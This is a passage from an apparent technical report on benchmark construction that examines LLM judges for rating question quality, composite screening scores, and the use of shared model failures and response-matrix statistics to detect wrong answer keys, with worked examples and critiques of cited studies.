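Some builders include paraphrases on purpose to test whether a model answers consistently, and deleting them would make that test impossible. Suppose a benchmark asks about each fact in five different ways and a model gets 70% of the answers right. It may get all five versions right for 70% of the facts and none for the rest, or it may get three or four versions right for every fact. To tell these apart, the builder should report both the average and the share of facts that the model gets right in every version. The standard error should be calculated from the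 number of facts, not the number of questions.

The same applies to safety tests, which often use many versions of a few harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that counting each prompt separately then overstates the evidence. If a model passes 1,000 unrelated prompts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the prompts have a design effect of 3.7, that limit rises to about 1.1%. This correction is rough, and the paper recommends a statistical model that allows the failure rate to differ between groups of prompts.

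## Controlled comparisons of automated ratings with human judgement

A similarity measure can show that two questions resemble each other, but judging whether a question is clear, relevant or well made requires reading it. Benchmark builders with thousands of questions often use an LLM judge for this. Several have had people and a model rate the same questions, though PetroBench's builders did not. The results of these comparisons vary with the kind of fault and how common it is.

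### How an LLM judge rates a question

The builder writes a rubric, a list of qualities or rules with a definition of each. The prompt contains the rubric, the question, usually the answer key, and sometimes examples that people have rated. The model returns a score, such as one from 1 to 5, or a yes/no verdict, often with a short reason. A fixed reply format lets a program read the result.

For BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues used a separate prompt for each of 19 writing rules, so every question requires 19 calls to the model. Each prompt gives the rule's name, its definition, three examples that break the rule and three that follow it. A single prompt covering all the rules would need only one call per question, but one overall judgement of the question may then influence every rating.

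What the judge can see also matters. *OpenHuEval* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Hungarian language and culture, used GPT-4o to check factual questions in two stages. GPT-4o first compared each question and answer with the Wikipedia material behind them. It then received only the question and answer, and judged whether the wording was precise enough for someone without the source. A judge that has the source could easily overlook a missing date or place name, because the source supplies it.

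The order of the answer options can also affect a judge's ratings. For the chemistry benchmark *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate each question three times with the options shuffled, and they averaged the ratings. They also asked it to write its analysis before giving a number.

### BenchMarker's test against human labels

BenchMarker checks multiple-choice questions for three flaws: giveaways in the options, writing errors and prior appearance online. To find giveaways, it has three leading models guess the answer from the options alone and takes the majority vote. To find writing errors, it applies 19 rules that Marie Tarrant and colleagues used in 2006 to assess nursing exams. The rules require, for example, a single best answer, plausible wrong options, options of similar length and numerical options in ascending order. To find questions already online,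 it searches the web for the question and its answer, and a judge decides whether any page contains the question almost word for word.

Balepur and colleagues tested these checks against 8,042 human labels: 271 for giveaways, 229 for presence online and 3,419 for writing rules in questions from machine-learning benchmarks. The other 4,123 cover the same writing rules in university exams and came from earlier work by other researchers. For the new labels, one author judged every item and another independently judged a sample. They agreed on 84% of the sample for giveaways and for presence online, and on at least 85% for each writing rule.

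The team compared 23 models as judges of giveaways and writing errors. The table shows the results for GPT-5. All precision and recall figures except the precision for presence online are calculated from the published accuracy, share of flawed items and F1 score (which combines precision and recall).

| Check | Share flawed | Accuracy | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giveaways | 36.5% | 0.816 | 0.61 | 74% | 77% |
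| Writing errors, machine-learning benchmarks | 25.6% | 0.808 | 0.50 | 62% | 64% |
| Writing errors, student exams | 7.5% | 0.871 | 0.30 | 29% | 49% |
| Presence online, using Google | 53.7% | 0.712 | 0.44 | 86% | 56% |

By accuracy, GPT-5 does best on student exams, but always answering "no flaw" would score higher there, at 0.925. Out of 1,000 exam labels, 75 record a broken rule. GPT-5 finds about 37 of these but also raises about 91 false alarms, so it makes 129 mistakes, compared with 75 for always answering "no flaw". Gemma-3 27B, a smaller open model, had an accuracy of 0.926 on the exams because it flagged almost nothing, and its kappa was 0.02.

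GPT-5's kappa fell from 0.50 on the machine-learning benchmarks to 0.30 on the exams mostly because flaws were rarer in the exams, so the drop does not mean that it understands exams less well. On the benchmarks, it caught 64% of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound cases. With the same rates and only 7.5% of cases flawed, its kappa would be 0.32 and its precision 28%, very close to its exam results. The benchmark figures also depend on how common flaws were in the sample. The team ran GPT-5 first and took up to ten questions that it flagged and ten that it passed from each benchmark, so flaws were probably more common in the sample than in the benchmarks themselves. A benchmark builder will get more out of a judge by using it on questions that already look suspicious, such as those with odd patterns in models' answers.

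Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5 on writing errors, with kappas of 0.53 on the benchmarks and 0.33 on the exams. SAQUET, an older tool that combines fixed rules with GPT-5, reached 0.48 on the exams, on which its developers had tuned it, but only 0.29 on the benchmarks. For presence online, flagging every question for which Google returned a result gave a kappa of 0.47, slightly above GPT-5's 0.44. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but their precision will also be lower when flaws are rare.

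### What removing the flagged questions changed

Balepur and colleagues then ran the toolkit on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. It found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, and giveaways in 23% of the questions from SocialIQA, a test of social common sense. In seven of the benchmarks, more than 90% of the questions broke at least two writing rules. Questions from student exams broke fewer rules than those written by crowdworkers or models, but were more often found online.

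The counts of writing errors probably include many false alarms, since each question is checked against 19 rules. At the false-alarm rate on the university exams, about 10% per rule, a flawless question would receive almost two false flags on average. The rate must vary, because the toolkit flagged only 5% of rule checks on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Some rules also concern style, and a question can still measure knowledge well if its numerical options are out of order.

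To see whether the flaws affect rankings, the team scored ten models on all the questions, on those without a given flaw, and on random subsets of the same size. Removing the questions found online or those with giveaways left the ranking unchanged. Removing questions with two or more writing errors moved models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The rank correlation with the full set was 0.927, compared with 0.986 after random removal, and the team found the difference statistically significant.

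The flags therefore pick out questions on which models behave differently, but they don't show that the new ranking is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by only 96.1% to 95.8%. To find out whether the new ranking is better, someone would need to compare both rankings with one based on expert-checked questions.

### BenchBuilder's score from 0 to 7

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early composite score. Its system, BenchBuilder, selects difficult requests from those people send to chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo gave each request one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The researchers started with 200,000 requests from Chatbot Arena and grouped them into about 4,000 topics. They discarded requests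 that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, then took two requests from each of 250 remaining topics.

Rating all 200,000 requests cost about $500, at roughly 250 tokens (word fragments) per request and $10 per million tokens. With Llama-3-70B, an open model, it would have cost about $45. Because the score is an equally weighted sum of seven qualities, a request can lack any one of them and still pass. An ambiguous request, which lacks specificity, can therefore pass if it has the other six.

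To test the score, Li and colleagues sampled 50 requests at each score from 0 to 7 and compared three pairs of models' answers to them. GPT-4-Turbo judged which answer was better. The stronger model won more often on higher-scoring requests, so those requests separated the models more clearly.

BenchBuilder was also tested on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, by comparing 250 selected requests with 250 random ones. The selected requests separated 86.7% of model pairs (the two models' confidence intervals did not overlap), while the random ones separated 75.6%. The rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena was 0.92 for the selected requests and 0.46 for the random ones. This is good evidence that the selection suits a benchmark meant to predict which model people will prefer. The evidence for the ratings themselves is weaker. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the majority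 of three other models on 85.6% of labels for 200 requests, but models that tend to make the same mistakes can agree on a wrong rating.

### Why separating models does not make a question correct

The requests in BenchBuilder have no answer keys, so its ratings could not identify wrong keys. Even the point for technical accuracy only indicates that a request demands a precise answer. Applying the same score to exam questions would favour difficult ones without checking whether their answer keys were correct.

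A faulty question can separate models' scores just as a difficult one can. MMLU-Pro, for example, includes extra options that a language model wrote to be wrong. Balepur and colleagues found a question in it about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but one of the added options is "does not change", which means the same thing. Models that solve the physics correctly split between the two, and those that choose "does not change" lose the mark. If the stronger models happen to choose "zero", the question scores highly on any measure of separation. By the toolkit's estimate, the share of questions with more than one right answer rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro.

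### Recent tests of composite scores

ChemExplain provides a more direct test because experts rated questions on both sides of the cut-off. Each question shows a molecule or reaction and asks which visible feature best explains an observed effect. The answer key comes from a published chemistry paper. GPT-5.2 rated 1,264 candidate questions from 1 to 5 on four qualities: whether the wrong options were plausible, whether the question tested an explanation, whether the keyed answer was clearly the best, and whether the picture was necessary. Chen and colleagues kept the 1,180 questions that averaged at least 4.0.

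Eight chemists then rated 600 of the accepted questions. Their average rating was 4.53, and all 600 questions would also have passed on the chemists' ratings. Without knowing GPT-5.2's decisions, they also rated 60 of the 84 rejected questions, giving them an average of 3.68, the same as GPT-5.2's. The composite score had therefore separated two groups that the chemists also rated differently. However, the equal averages don't show that the chemists and GPT-5.2 agreed on individual questions, and with so few candidates rejected, there was little chance for the screen to wrongly accept or reject many questions.

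The chemists also answered the 600 questions before seeing the evidence from the papers. For 94.0% of the questions, at least five of the eight chemists chose the keyed answer. The other 36 questions may have had wrong keys or been too hard. All 36 had passed the screen, and they also passed on the chemists' quality ratings, which were made after reading the evidence. A question rated 1 for having a clearly best answer still passes if its other three ratings are 5, because its average of 4.0 meets the cut-off.

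Agreement figures from different studies can be hard to compare. Chen and colleagues' *ChemExplain* reports agreement of 0.92 between GPT-5.2 and the chemists, and 0.91 among the chemists. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark based on intelligence reports, reports a kappa of only 0.24 between its human annotators, even though at least two of the three agreed on 99% of ratings and all three agreed on 63%. In both studies, most ratings were near the top of the scale. The main difference is that *ChemExplain* uses Gwet's AC2, which corrects for much less chance agreement when one rating dominates.

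Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 questions as bad, but only one question is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100. Under kappa, the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so the score is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. Under Gwet's measure, it is 9.5%, so the score is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91. Both calculations are right, and the raters agree that most questions are good. But a builder wants to know which questions to remove, and the raters agree on only one of the nine that either of them marked as bad.

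Weighted agreement scores can also hide disagreement. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge with two students on 20 tasks, each rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Weighted kappa was 0.89 and 0.88 between the judge and each student, and 0.90 between the two students. This version of kappa counts a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. Raters who often differ by one point can therefore have a high kappa, even though one point may decide whether a question passes. Twenty tasks are also very few for validating a filter that will be applied to a whole benchmark.

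The choice of human reference can matter as much as the formula. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews studies in which models mostly judged answers rather than questions. In one study, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In *Multimodal QUD* (2026), an expert compared human and GPT-5-mini ratings of questions about scientific figures without knowing which were which. The expert called them equally good in 46% to 92% of cases, depending on the quality being rated. Hiding the source is a sensible precaution, though only one expert took part.

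### Choosing the best of a batch

A fixed cut-off works poorly if a judge gives nearly everything a similar score. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) notes that models' scores for research articles bunch together and are usually higher than people's. A score of 3.05 means little by itself, but it can help rank an article against others.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026), three models marked engineering answers from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 0.41 points below the overall average and Mistral Small 3 marked 0.29 above it, but all three judges ranked the tested models in the same order. If judges of questions differ as much, changing the judge could change how many questions a benchmark keeps while hardly affecting how the questions rank.

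For the part of OpenHuEval that uses questions from a Hungarian forum, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare questions instead of giving each an absolute score. After removing duplicates, they had about 134,000 questions. They repeatedly gave GPT-4o five questions and had it choose the best two, using ten criteria such as relevance to Hungary, ambiguity and the reasoning required. A question that lost one comparison could still survive the round by winning two others. Each round removed 65% of the questions. The number of rounds varied by topic, but roughly 2,000 questions remained, about what four rounds would leave (134,000 × 0.35⁴).

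Having GPT-4o choose two questions from every five requires no agreed meaning for a score of 4, and it lets the builder decide how many questions to keep. But GPT-4o has to choose exactly two, even if all five are good or all five are bad. The builders checked about 200 of the choices by hand and approved more than 80%. They don't say how often people would have approved questions picked at random, so it is hard to tell how much GPT-4o's judgement contributed to that rate.

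For OpenHuEval's factual questions, GPT-4o instead gave yes/no verdicts on four criteria and kept the 5,503 of 9,424 questions that passed all four. Two native speakers then reviewed each remaining question and answered it without seeing the answer key. Both reviewers approved the question and matched the key in 2,134 cases, or 39%. Some of the other questions may have been sound but obscure, so 61% is too high an estimate of GPT-4o's mistakes. Even so, without the human review, the benchmark would have included thousands of questions that at least one reviewer rejected or answered differently from the key.

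### Rating a sample

ERI contains engineering questions and reference answers generated by GPT-5 Mini. After removing duplicates and malformed records, Naser and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate a random 10% of the remaining pairs from 1 to 5. Rating a sample is an inexpensive way to estimate overall quality. A tenth of the 53,429 released pairs is about 5,340. If 2% of those were poor, the estimate for the whole set would be 2%, plus or minus about 0.4 percentage points.

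But rating only a sample leaves the rest of the set unscreened. At that rate, the other 90% would still contain about 960 unidentified poor pairs. The estimate also includes the judge's errors, which a larger sample would not reduce. A builder could correct for them by having engineers rate a few hundred of the sampled pairs. Naser and colleagues plan to add expert checks of this kind.

### Repairing questions automatically

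A judge's verdict can also lead to a repair. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Datasets Start from RefineLab*, describe a system that can remove questions, write new ones, replace wrong options and correct errors. It first tries each kind of edit that changes topic coverage or difficulty on a small batch to estimate the gain in quality and the cost in tokens. It then chooses the edits with the greatest total gain that fit the budget:

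maximise Σ xᵢₖ Δᵢₖ, subject to Σ xᵢₖ cᵢₖ ≤ B

Here xᵢₖ is 1 if question i receives edit k and 0 otherwise, Δᵢₖ is the estimated gain, cᵢₖ is the cost and B is the budget. Applying every edit with GPT-4o costs up to about $0.03 per question.

RefineLab looks for errors in mathematical questions by having a language model write a derivation that a program can check. For factual questions, it retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks the model to find and correct any conflict with them. Human annotators judged that RefineLab had corrected 90% to 95% of the errors it flagged in four datasets. They also examined 400 questions from each of five refined datasets and found errors in 1.0% to 3.0% of them.

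These results are encouraging, but Luo and colleagues give error rates only for the refined datasets, so the improvement is unknown. The correction rate covers only errors the system noticed. Refining GSM8K also widened the gap among the top five models from 2.2 to 11.8 percentage points, mainly by making the questions harder. The refined GSM8K had the highest error rate of the five refined datasets, at 3.0%, so clearer separation between models did not mean fewer errors.

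Repairing a benchmark can introduce new faults. GoldenSwag is a cleaned version of HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending to a passage. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the cleaning reduced the share of questions with several right answers from 18% to 4%, but raised the share with grammatical mismatches from 68% to 79%. They recommend checking a benchmark again after every repair and advise against relying on their toolkit without human involvement.

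### Judging questions that the judge cannot answer

A common objection to LLM judges is that a model cannot reliably rate a question it cannot solve, because it may accept any wrong answer key that sounds plausible. Automatic screening would then be weakest on the hardest questions, where benchmark builders most need help.

Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Solving x³ − 2x² − 9 = 0 takes some work, but checking x = 3 takes one line: 27 − 18 − 9 = 0. OpenHuEval gives an example with factual questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answer keys from Wikipedia material, and native speakers independently confirmed the keys that were kept. When GPT-4o later answered the final 1,293 questions without that material, it got only 50.3% right, so it had written correct keys for hundreds of questions that it could not answer from memory.

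This supports the reply only where the judge has something to check the answer against. A judge can check a solution to an equation by substituting x = 3, but has no similar way to check a founding date. Even having the source is not enough, since GPT-4o's own checks passed many questions that the native speakers did not.

The agreement between GPT-5.2 and the chemists in ChemExplain is weaker evidence than it first appears. They gave similar ratings for whether the keyed answer was clearly the best, even though the questions were hard enough that the best of the 12 models tested answered only 78.6% correctly. But nearly all of the ratings were high, so a judge that approved almost every key would also have agreed with the chemists most of the time.

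*QuantumBench* (2025) compared human experts' and GPT-5's ratings of the difficulty of quantum-physics questions on a five-level scale. The experts placed most questions at levels 2 and 3, while GPT-5 spread them about evenly over levels 2 to 4. The paper suggests that long descriptions and many equations may have made elementary problems look hard. If so, a screen that rewards complexity, as BenchBuilder's does, could favour long questions.

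The objection applies mainly to wrong answer keys, because a judge can notice a missing option or a grammatical clue without solving the question. A benchmark builder could test the objection directly by mixing questions whose keys are known to be wrong with sound ones, having the judge answer each without the key, and then asking it to check the keys. If the judge caught far fewer wrong keys among the questions it had failed, the objection would be right. None of the comparisons above separates the judge's errors this way.

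In a petroleum benchmark, a program could recalculate the pressure under 2,000 metres of drilling mud with a density of 1,200 kg/m³ (1,200 × 9.81 × 2,000, or about 23.5 million pascals). An automated judge given that result could reject a wrong answer key even if it made mistakes when doing the calculation itself. For a question about which additive suits a particular rock formation, the judge would need a reliable source. If there is none, a specialist should review the question.

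## Studies of model answers as a sign of faulty questions

A benchmark builder can have several models answer a question and compare their answers with the key, instead of asking a model to rate the question. This method needs no rubric and can expose faults that are hard to see by reading. When several models consistently miss a fixed-answer question, PetroBench's specialists look in particular for a wrong key or ambiguous wording. Wang and colleagues argue that when models of different abilities all get the same question wrong, the question is more likely to be at fault than the models.

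### What shared failures catch and miss

The check works best when the models are accurate on the subject and the answer key is wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives an example from MMLU, where the key to an econometrics question defines a parsimonious model as one with too many variables. A language model that uses the correct definition will choose "as few variables as possible" and be marked wrong. Failures shared by several models can also expose marking faults that cannot be found by reading the question. On a GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

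A wrong key goes undetected if the models make the same mistake, as happened with questions from the exercise websites behind *SuperGPQA*. Models may also have learned the key itself. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) that agreed with 78% of the keys they had flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them. PetroBench takes questions from textbooks and online documents, so models could have memorised some of its wrong keys too.

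The check also flags sound but hard questions, and petroleum engineering has many of these. The eight models tested on the finished benchmark averaged 48.5% on multiple-choice questions and 67.0% on true/false ones, where guessing would give 50%. The published rule doesn't specify how many models take part or how many have to fail. If a question were flagged whenever half of them failed it, the specialists would have had to review a large part of the pool.

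Models may also fail for reasons other than a faulty question or a lack of knowledge. Grok-4.2 answered 11 of the 100 multiple-choice questions on drilling correctly, fewer than the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Wang and colleagues attribute this to over-reasoning, but a scoring program that misread some of the model's replies would produce the same result.

### How many failed questions are faulty

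Suppose a pool of 2,000 questions contains 100 faulty ones, or 5%. The models fail 95% of the faulty questions and 10% of the sound ones, which makes 95 faulty and 190 sound. A third of the 285 failed questions are therefore faulty. In general,

faulty share of failed questions = πc / (πc + (1 − π)h)

where π is the faulty share of the pool, c is the share of faulty questions that the models fail, and h is the share of sound questions that they fail. Better models fail fewer sound questions, so h falls:

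| Sound questions failed | Faulty among the failed | Sound among the failed | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 950 | 9% |
| 30% | 95 | 570 | 14% |
| 10% | 95 | 190 | 33% |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 2% | 95 | 38 | 71% |
| 1% | 95 | 19 | 83% |

Wang and colleagues' argument holds only in the last two rows of the table. In the 10% row, a failed question is still twice as likely to be sound as faulty. The true share of sound questions that models fail could be closer to the top of the table when the models are as weak on the subject as those tested on PetroBench's multiple-choice questions, depending on how many models have to fail a question for it to count as failed. The share is probably closer to the bottom for school mathematics, where leading models now make few mistakes.

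The table assumes that the models fail nearly every faulty question. If they give the same wrong answer as the answer key on half of these questions, c is 50%. At h = 10%, the faulty share of failed questions then falls to 21%, and 50 faulty questions pass the check.

### Requiring more models to fail

A builder can also make the check stricter by requiring more models to fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. People had relabelled all 50,000 images in its validation set, so Guo could count how many of the images that classifiers failed were mislabelled. The last two columns are calculated from Guo's figures using the formula above.

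| Classifiers that must fail | Images failed | Mislabelled share of those | Mislabelled images caught | Sound images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 25% | 28% | 63% | 20% |
| Four | 11% | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| All 66 | 4% | 61% | 21% | 2% |

Requiring all 66 classifiers to fail, instead of using just one, raises precision from 28% to 61% but lowers recall from 63% to 21%. The strictest check misses a wrong label if even one classifier happens to predict it. A builder who wants to find most of the faults therefore needs a looser rule and more reviewers.

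Guo found a similar pattern in questions about images. In a sample from the benchmark VQA v2, 19% of the official answers were disputed, meaning that fewer than half of ten annotators had given them. Among the questions that six models all failed, 66% of the official answers were disputed. A disputed answer may still be correct, so it is weaker evidence of a faulty question than a wrong label is.

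### Why the same filter helps in review and harms in selection

The 285 failed questions in the first example are a good list for reviewers to check, but they would make a poor benchmark. The table compares three ways of handling them, assuming that experts identify every faulty question they review.

| Treatment of failed questions | Questions released | Faulty questions released |
|---|---|---|
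| Experts review them and remove the faulty ones | 1,905 | 5 (0.3%) |
| The builder removes all of them | 1,715 | 5 (0.3%) |
| The builder releases only these | 285 | 95 (33%) |

The first option takes about 140 hours at half an hour per question. The second avoids that work but loses 190 of the hardest sound questions. The third limits a perfect model's score to 67%, which makes the benchmark look harder than it is.

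Builders nevertheless use model failure as a test of difficulty, because a benchmark that current models answer almost entirely correctly can't distinguish between later models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, selected questions that models failed, and SimpleQA Verified favoured hard questions when removing near-duplicates. For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of questions with images, the builders ran four models in turn and removed every question that any of them answered correctly. After the removal of near-duplicates and broken images, this reduced a manually verified pool of 68,214 questions to 3,466.

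KMMMU used models only to select for difficulty and relied on source keys and human checks for validity. Checking validity before filtering for difficulty is the right order, but the validity check has to be very accurate. The final set is about 5% of the pool, so the filter could multiply the faulty share by up to 20. If 1% of the verified questions were still faulty and 80% of those survived all four models, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty (0.01 × 0.80 / 0.051). These error rates are invented, but they show why the final questions are worth checking again.

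Guo's results support a second check. Guo kept an image as verified when both relabellings confirmed that it showed only the object named in its label. Classifiers not used in the selection scored 22% on images that at least 50 of the original 66 classifiers had got wrong, and 44% on the 444 verified images. The verified images were still hard, but much of the apparent difficulty had come from bad labels.

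### When models agree on another answer

A failed question may seem more suspicious if the models all choose the same answer instead of the one in the answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve missed 107 of them, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 (61%). For questions on which the four leading models disagreed with each other, it faulted 60 of 445 keys (13%). However, no clinician checked these judgements, and Claude Opus 5.5 may make the same mistakes as the models it was judging.

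Models often agree on wrong answers even when the key is sound. On a Colombian law benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If sound but hard questions produce agreement that often, agreement is weak evidence that the key is wrong. As a rough guide, even if a wrong key always produced agreement, seeing agreement would raise the chance of a fault in the first example only from 33% to 36%.

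A builder should therefore not replace a key with the models' majority answer. In the Colombian study, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 27 of 48 runs on a physics problem about effective gravity returned the same wrong value, so a vote could have made that error the new key. The study therefore uses the textbook's printed answer wherever there is one.

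Before counting a failure against the models, the same study applies three tests that would suit any benchmark with calculations:

1. Check whether the models' values match the key after a change of order, sign or unit. If they do, the mismatch may be a marking or data fault.
2. Derive the answer independently, or see whether several leading models arrive at it.
3. Check whether the disagreement comes from another reasonable reading of the question or from different published formulas for the same chart.

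### Patterns in a table of models and questions

*Fantastic Bugs* uses information about which models failed each question, which a count of failures discards. Its method starts from a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. The following invented example lists six models from strongest to weakest.

| Model | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question | Question with wrong key |
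|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four models fail the hard question and four fail the wrongly keyed one, so the number of failures doesn't distinguish them. But the two strongest models pass the hard question, while only weak models match the wrong key. The medium question has a correlation of 0.71 with the hard question and −0.71 with the wrongly keyed one. The wrongly keyed question's average correlation with the other three is −0.61.

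*Fantastic Bugs* explains why sound questions should not behave like this. Researchers who summarise a benchmark by its average score treat that score as containing everything the answers reveal about a model's ability. If so, and if answers to different questions are independent for models of equal ability, the chance of a correct answer has to follow the Rasch model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

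Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. For every question, the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Take any two models and any two questions, j and k. The abler model has the higher chance on both, so the product of the differences can't be negative:

(pⱼ(θ) − pⱼ(θ′)) × (pₖ(θ) − pₖ(θ′)) ≥ 0

The average of this product over all pairs of models is twice the covariance between the questions, so the covariance and the correlation can't be negative either, apart from sampling error. A wrong answer key can reverse the relationship, because more capable models are less likely to match it.

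The method calculates three measures for each question. The first is the question's average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions, which estimates the correlation between the continuous abilities assumed to underlie right and wrong answers. The second is the scalability coefficient, which compares the question's covariances with those expected by chance. The third is the correlation between results on the question and the models' total scores. The calculation takes a minute for about 1,000 questions. Experts review the questions with the lowest values first.

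None of these measures works for a question that every model fails, because the scores are all zero and a correlation can't be calculated without variation. Land and Bikel had to set such questions aside and examine them separately. PetroBench's simple check can catch these questions, so a benchmark builder has reason to use it alongside these measures.

### Results on GSM8K and eight other benchmarks

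*Fantastic Bugs* first tested the measures on 997 GSM8K questions answered by 90 models. The labels came from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), which revised questions from fifteen benchmarks because label errors were hiding real failures by leading models. It found 88 of the 997 questions to be wrong or ambiguous. Stanford AI Lab's summary of *Fantastic Bugs* gives the error rate as 5%, but 88 out of 997 is 8.8%.

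All three measures found faulty questions faster than two simpler methods, one based on how much the models' answers varied and the other on their agreement. Each measure found many faults near the top of its list and far fewer further down, and each missed some that another found. Flagging every question that at least one measure marked as suspicious eventually caught more faults than flagging only those marked by all three, but a higher share of the questions marked by all three were faulty.

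Experts then reviewed the 50 questions with the lowest average tetrachoric correlation in each of nine benchmarks. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for the Thai exams. The highest precision on any benchmark was 84%, with 42 of the 50 questions found faulty. On GSM8K, the expert found 16 faulty questions that the earlier revision had missed.

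Some of these faults are hard to see in the text. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software misread the numeral seven as the similar-looking numeral three, which removed the correct option. A safety question written in Australian slang asked for a story about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" meant a woman. Models that wrote about an actual bird scored better because they avoided the stereotype the question was testing for.

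The 84% figure also depends on how strictly the experts judged. For example, they counted the key as wrong in a question that asks for the factors of 36 − 9x². Three of the four options equal this expression, but the key is the only one of the three that is fully factored, and many teachers would accept it. The experts reviewed only the flagged questions, so the study doesn't show how many unflagged ones they would have called faulty.

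Correcting faults can change a ranking considerably. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the revision and the second-highest after it.

### A first pass by an LLM judge

To save expert time, the Stanford team had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, review the first 100 GSM8K questions. o1 received each question with its answer key and several models' answers. It then classified the question as valid or invalid, named the type of fault and gave a short reason, so an expert only had to check the reason. Without the models' answers, o1 couldn't detect that the scoring program had rejected a correct reply.

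The study reports a precision of 98%, but about 28 of the roughly 30 faulty questions had marking faults. To find these, o1 mostly had to recognise that two forms of an answer, such as 15 and 15.0, mean the same thing. Only about two had a wrong key or ambiguous wording, too few to show how well o1 detects those faults. With about 30 faulty questions, even one false alarm would reduce precision to 97% or less, so the 98% may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly.

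### How many models are enough

*Fantastic Bugs* recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large models, and updating the set quarterly. In its GSM8K tests, precision rose as the team added models and organisations. Land and Bikel's results let readers compare a more elaborate method with a simple count as the number of models falls.

For each question, their method fits two curves to the relationship between a model's ability and its chance of matching the key, one rising towards 1 and the other falling towards 0. If the falling curve fits better, the key is suspicious. The simple method counts how many of the ten strongest models fail the question. The table shows each method's precision on the 100 questions it ranks as most suspicious, excluding those with no single right answer.

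| Models | Comparing curves | Counting failures of the strongest ten |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% (all seven) |

With 15 models or fewer, the simple count does as well as the curves, so a builder in PetroBench's position, with perhaps eight models, gains little from complex statistics. Weak models fail many sound questions, so their failures add little information. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, precision was 91.5% when Land and Bikel counted only the ten strongest models and 73.5% when they counted all 114. These figures rely on GPT-5.4's labels and a pool of about 19,000 questions. Precision would probably be lower in a smaller pool with fewer faults.

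Models also resemble one another, so 80 models provide less evidence than 80 unrelated ones would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so using better models will not necessarily solve the problem. If 80 models came from ten developers, eight from each, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5 within each developer, they would be equivalent to about 18 unrelated models under the design-effect formula.

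A new benchmark has no model answers to analyse before release, so a builder following the advice in *Fantastic Bugs* would have to collect 60,000 to 80,000 answers for 1,000 questions. The method takes much less work for published benchmarks, whose leaderboards may already hold the answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for each question so that others can find faults. In its analysis of 122 models and 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, estimates of how well each question separates strong models from weak ones stayed fairly stable when any one developer's models were left out.

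### When a benchmark tests several abilities

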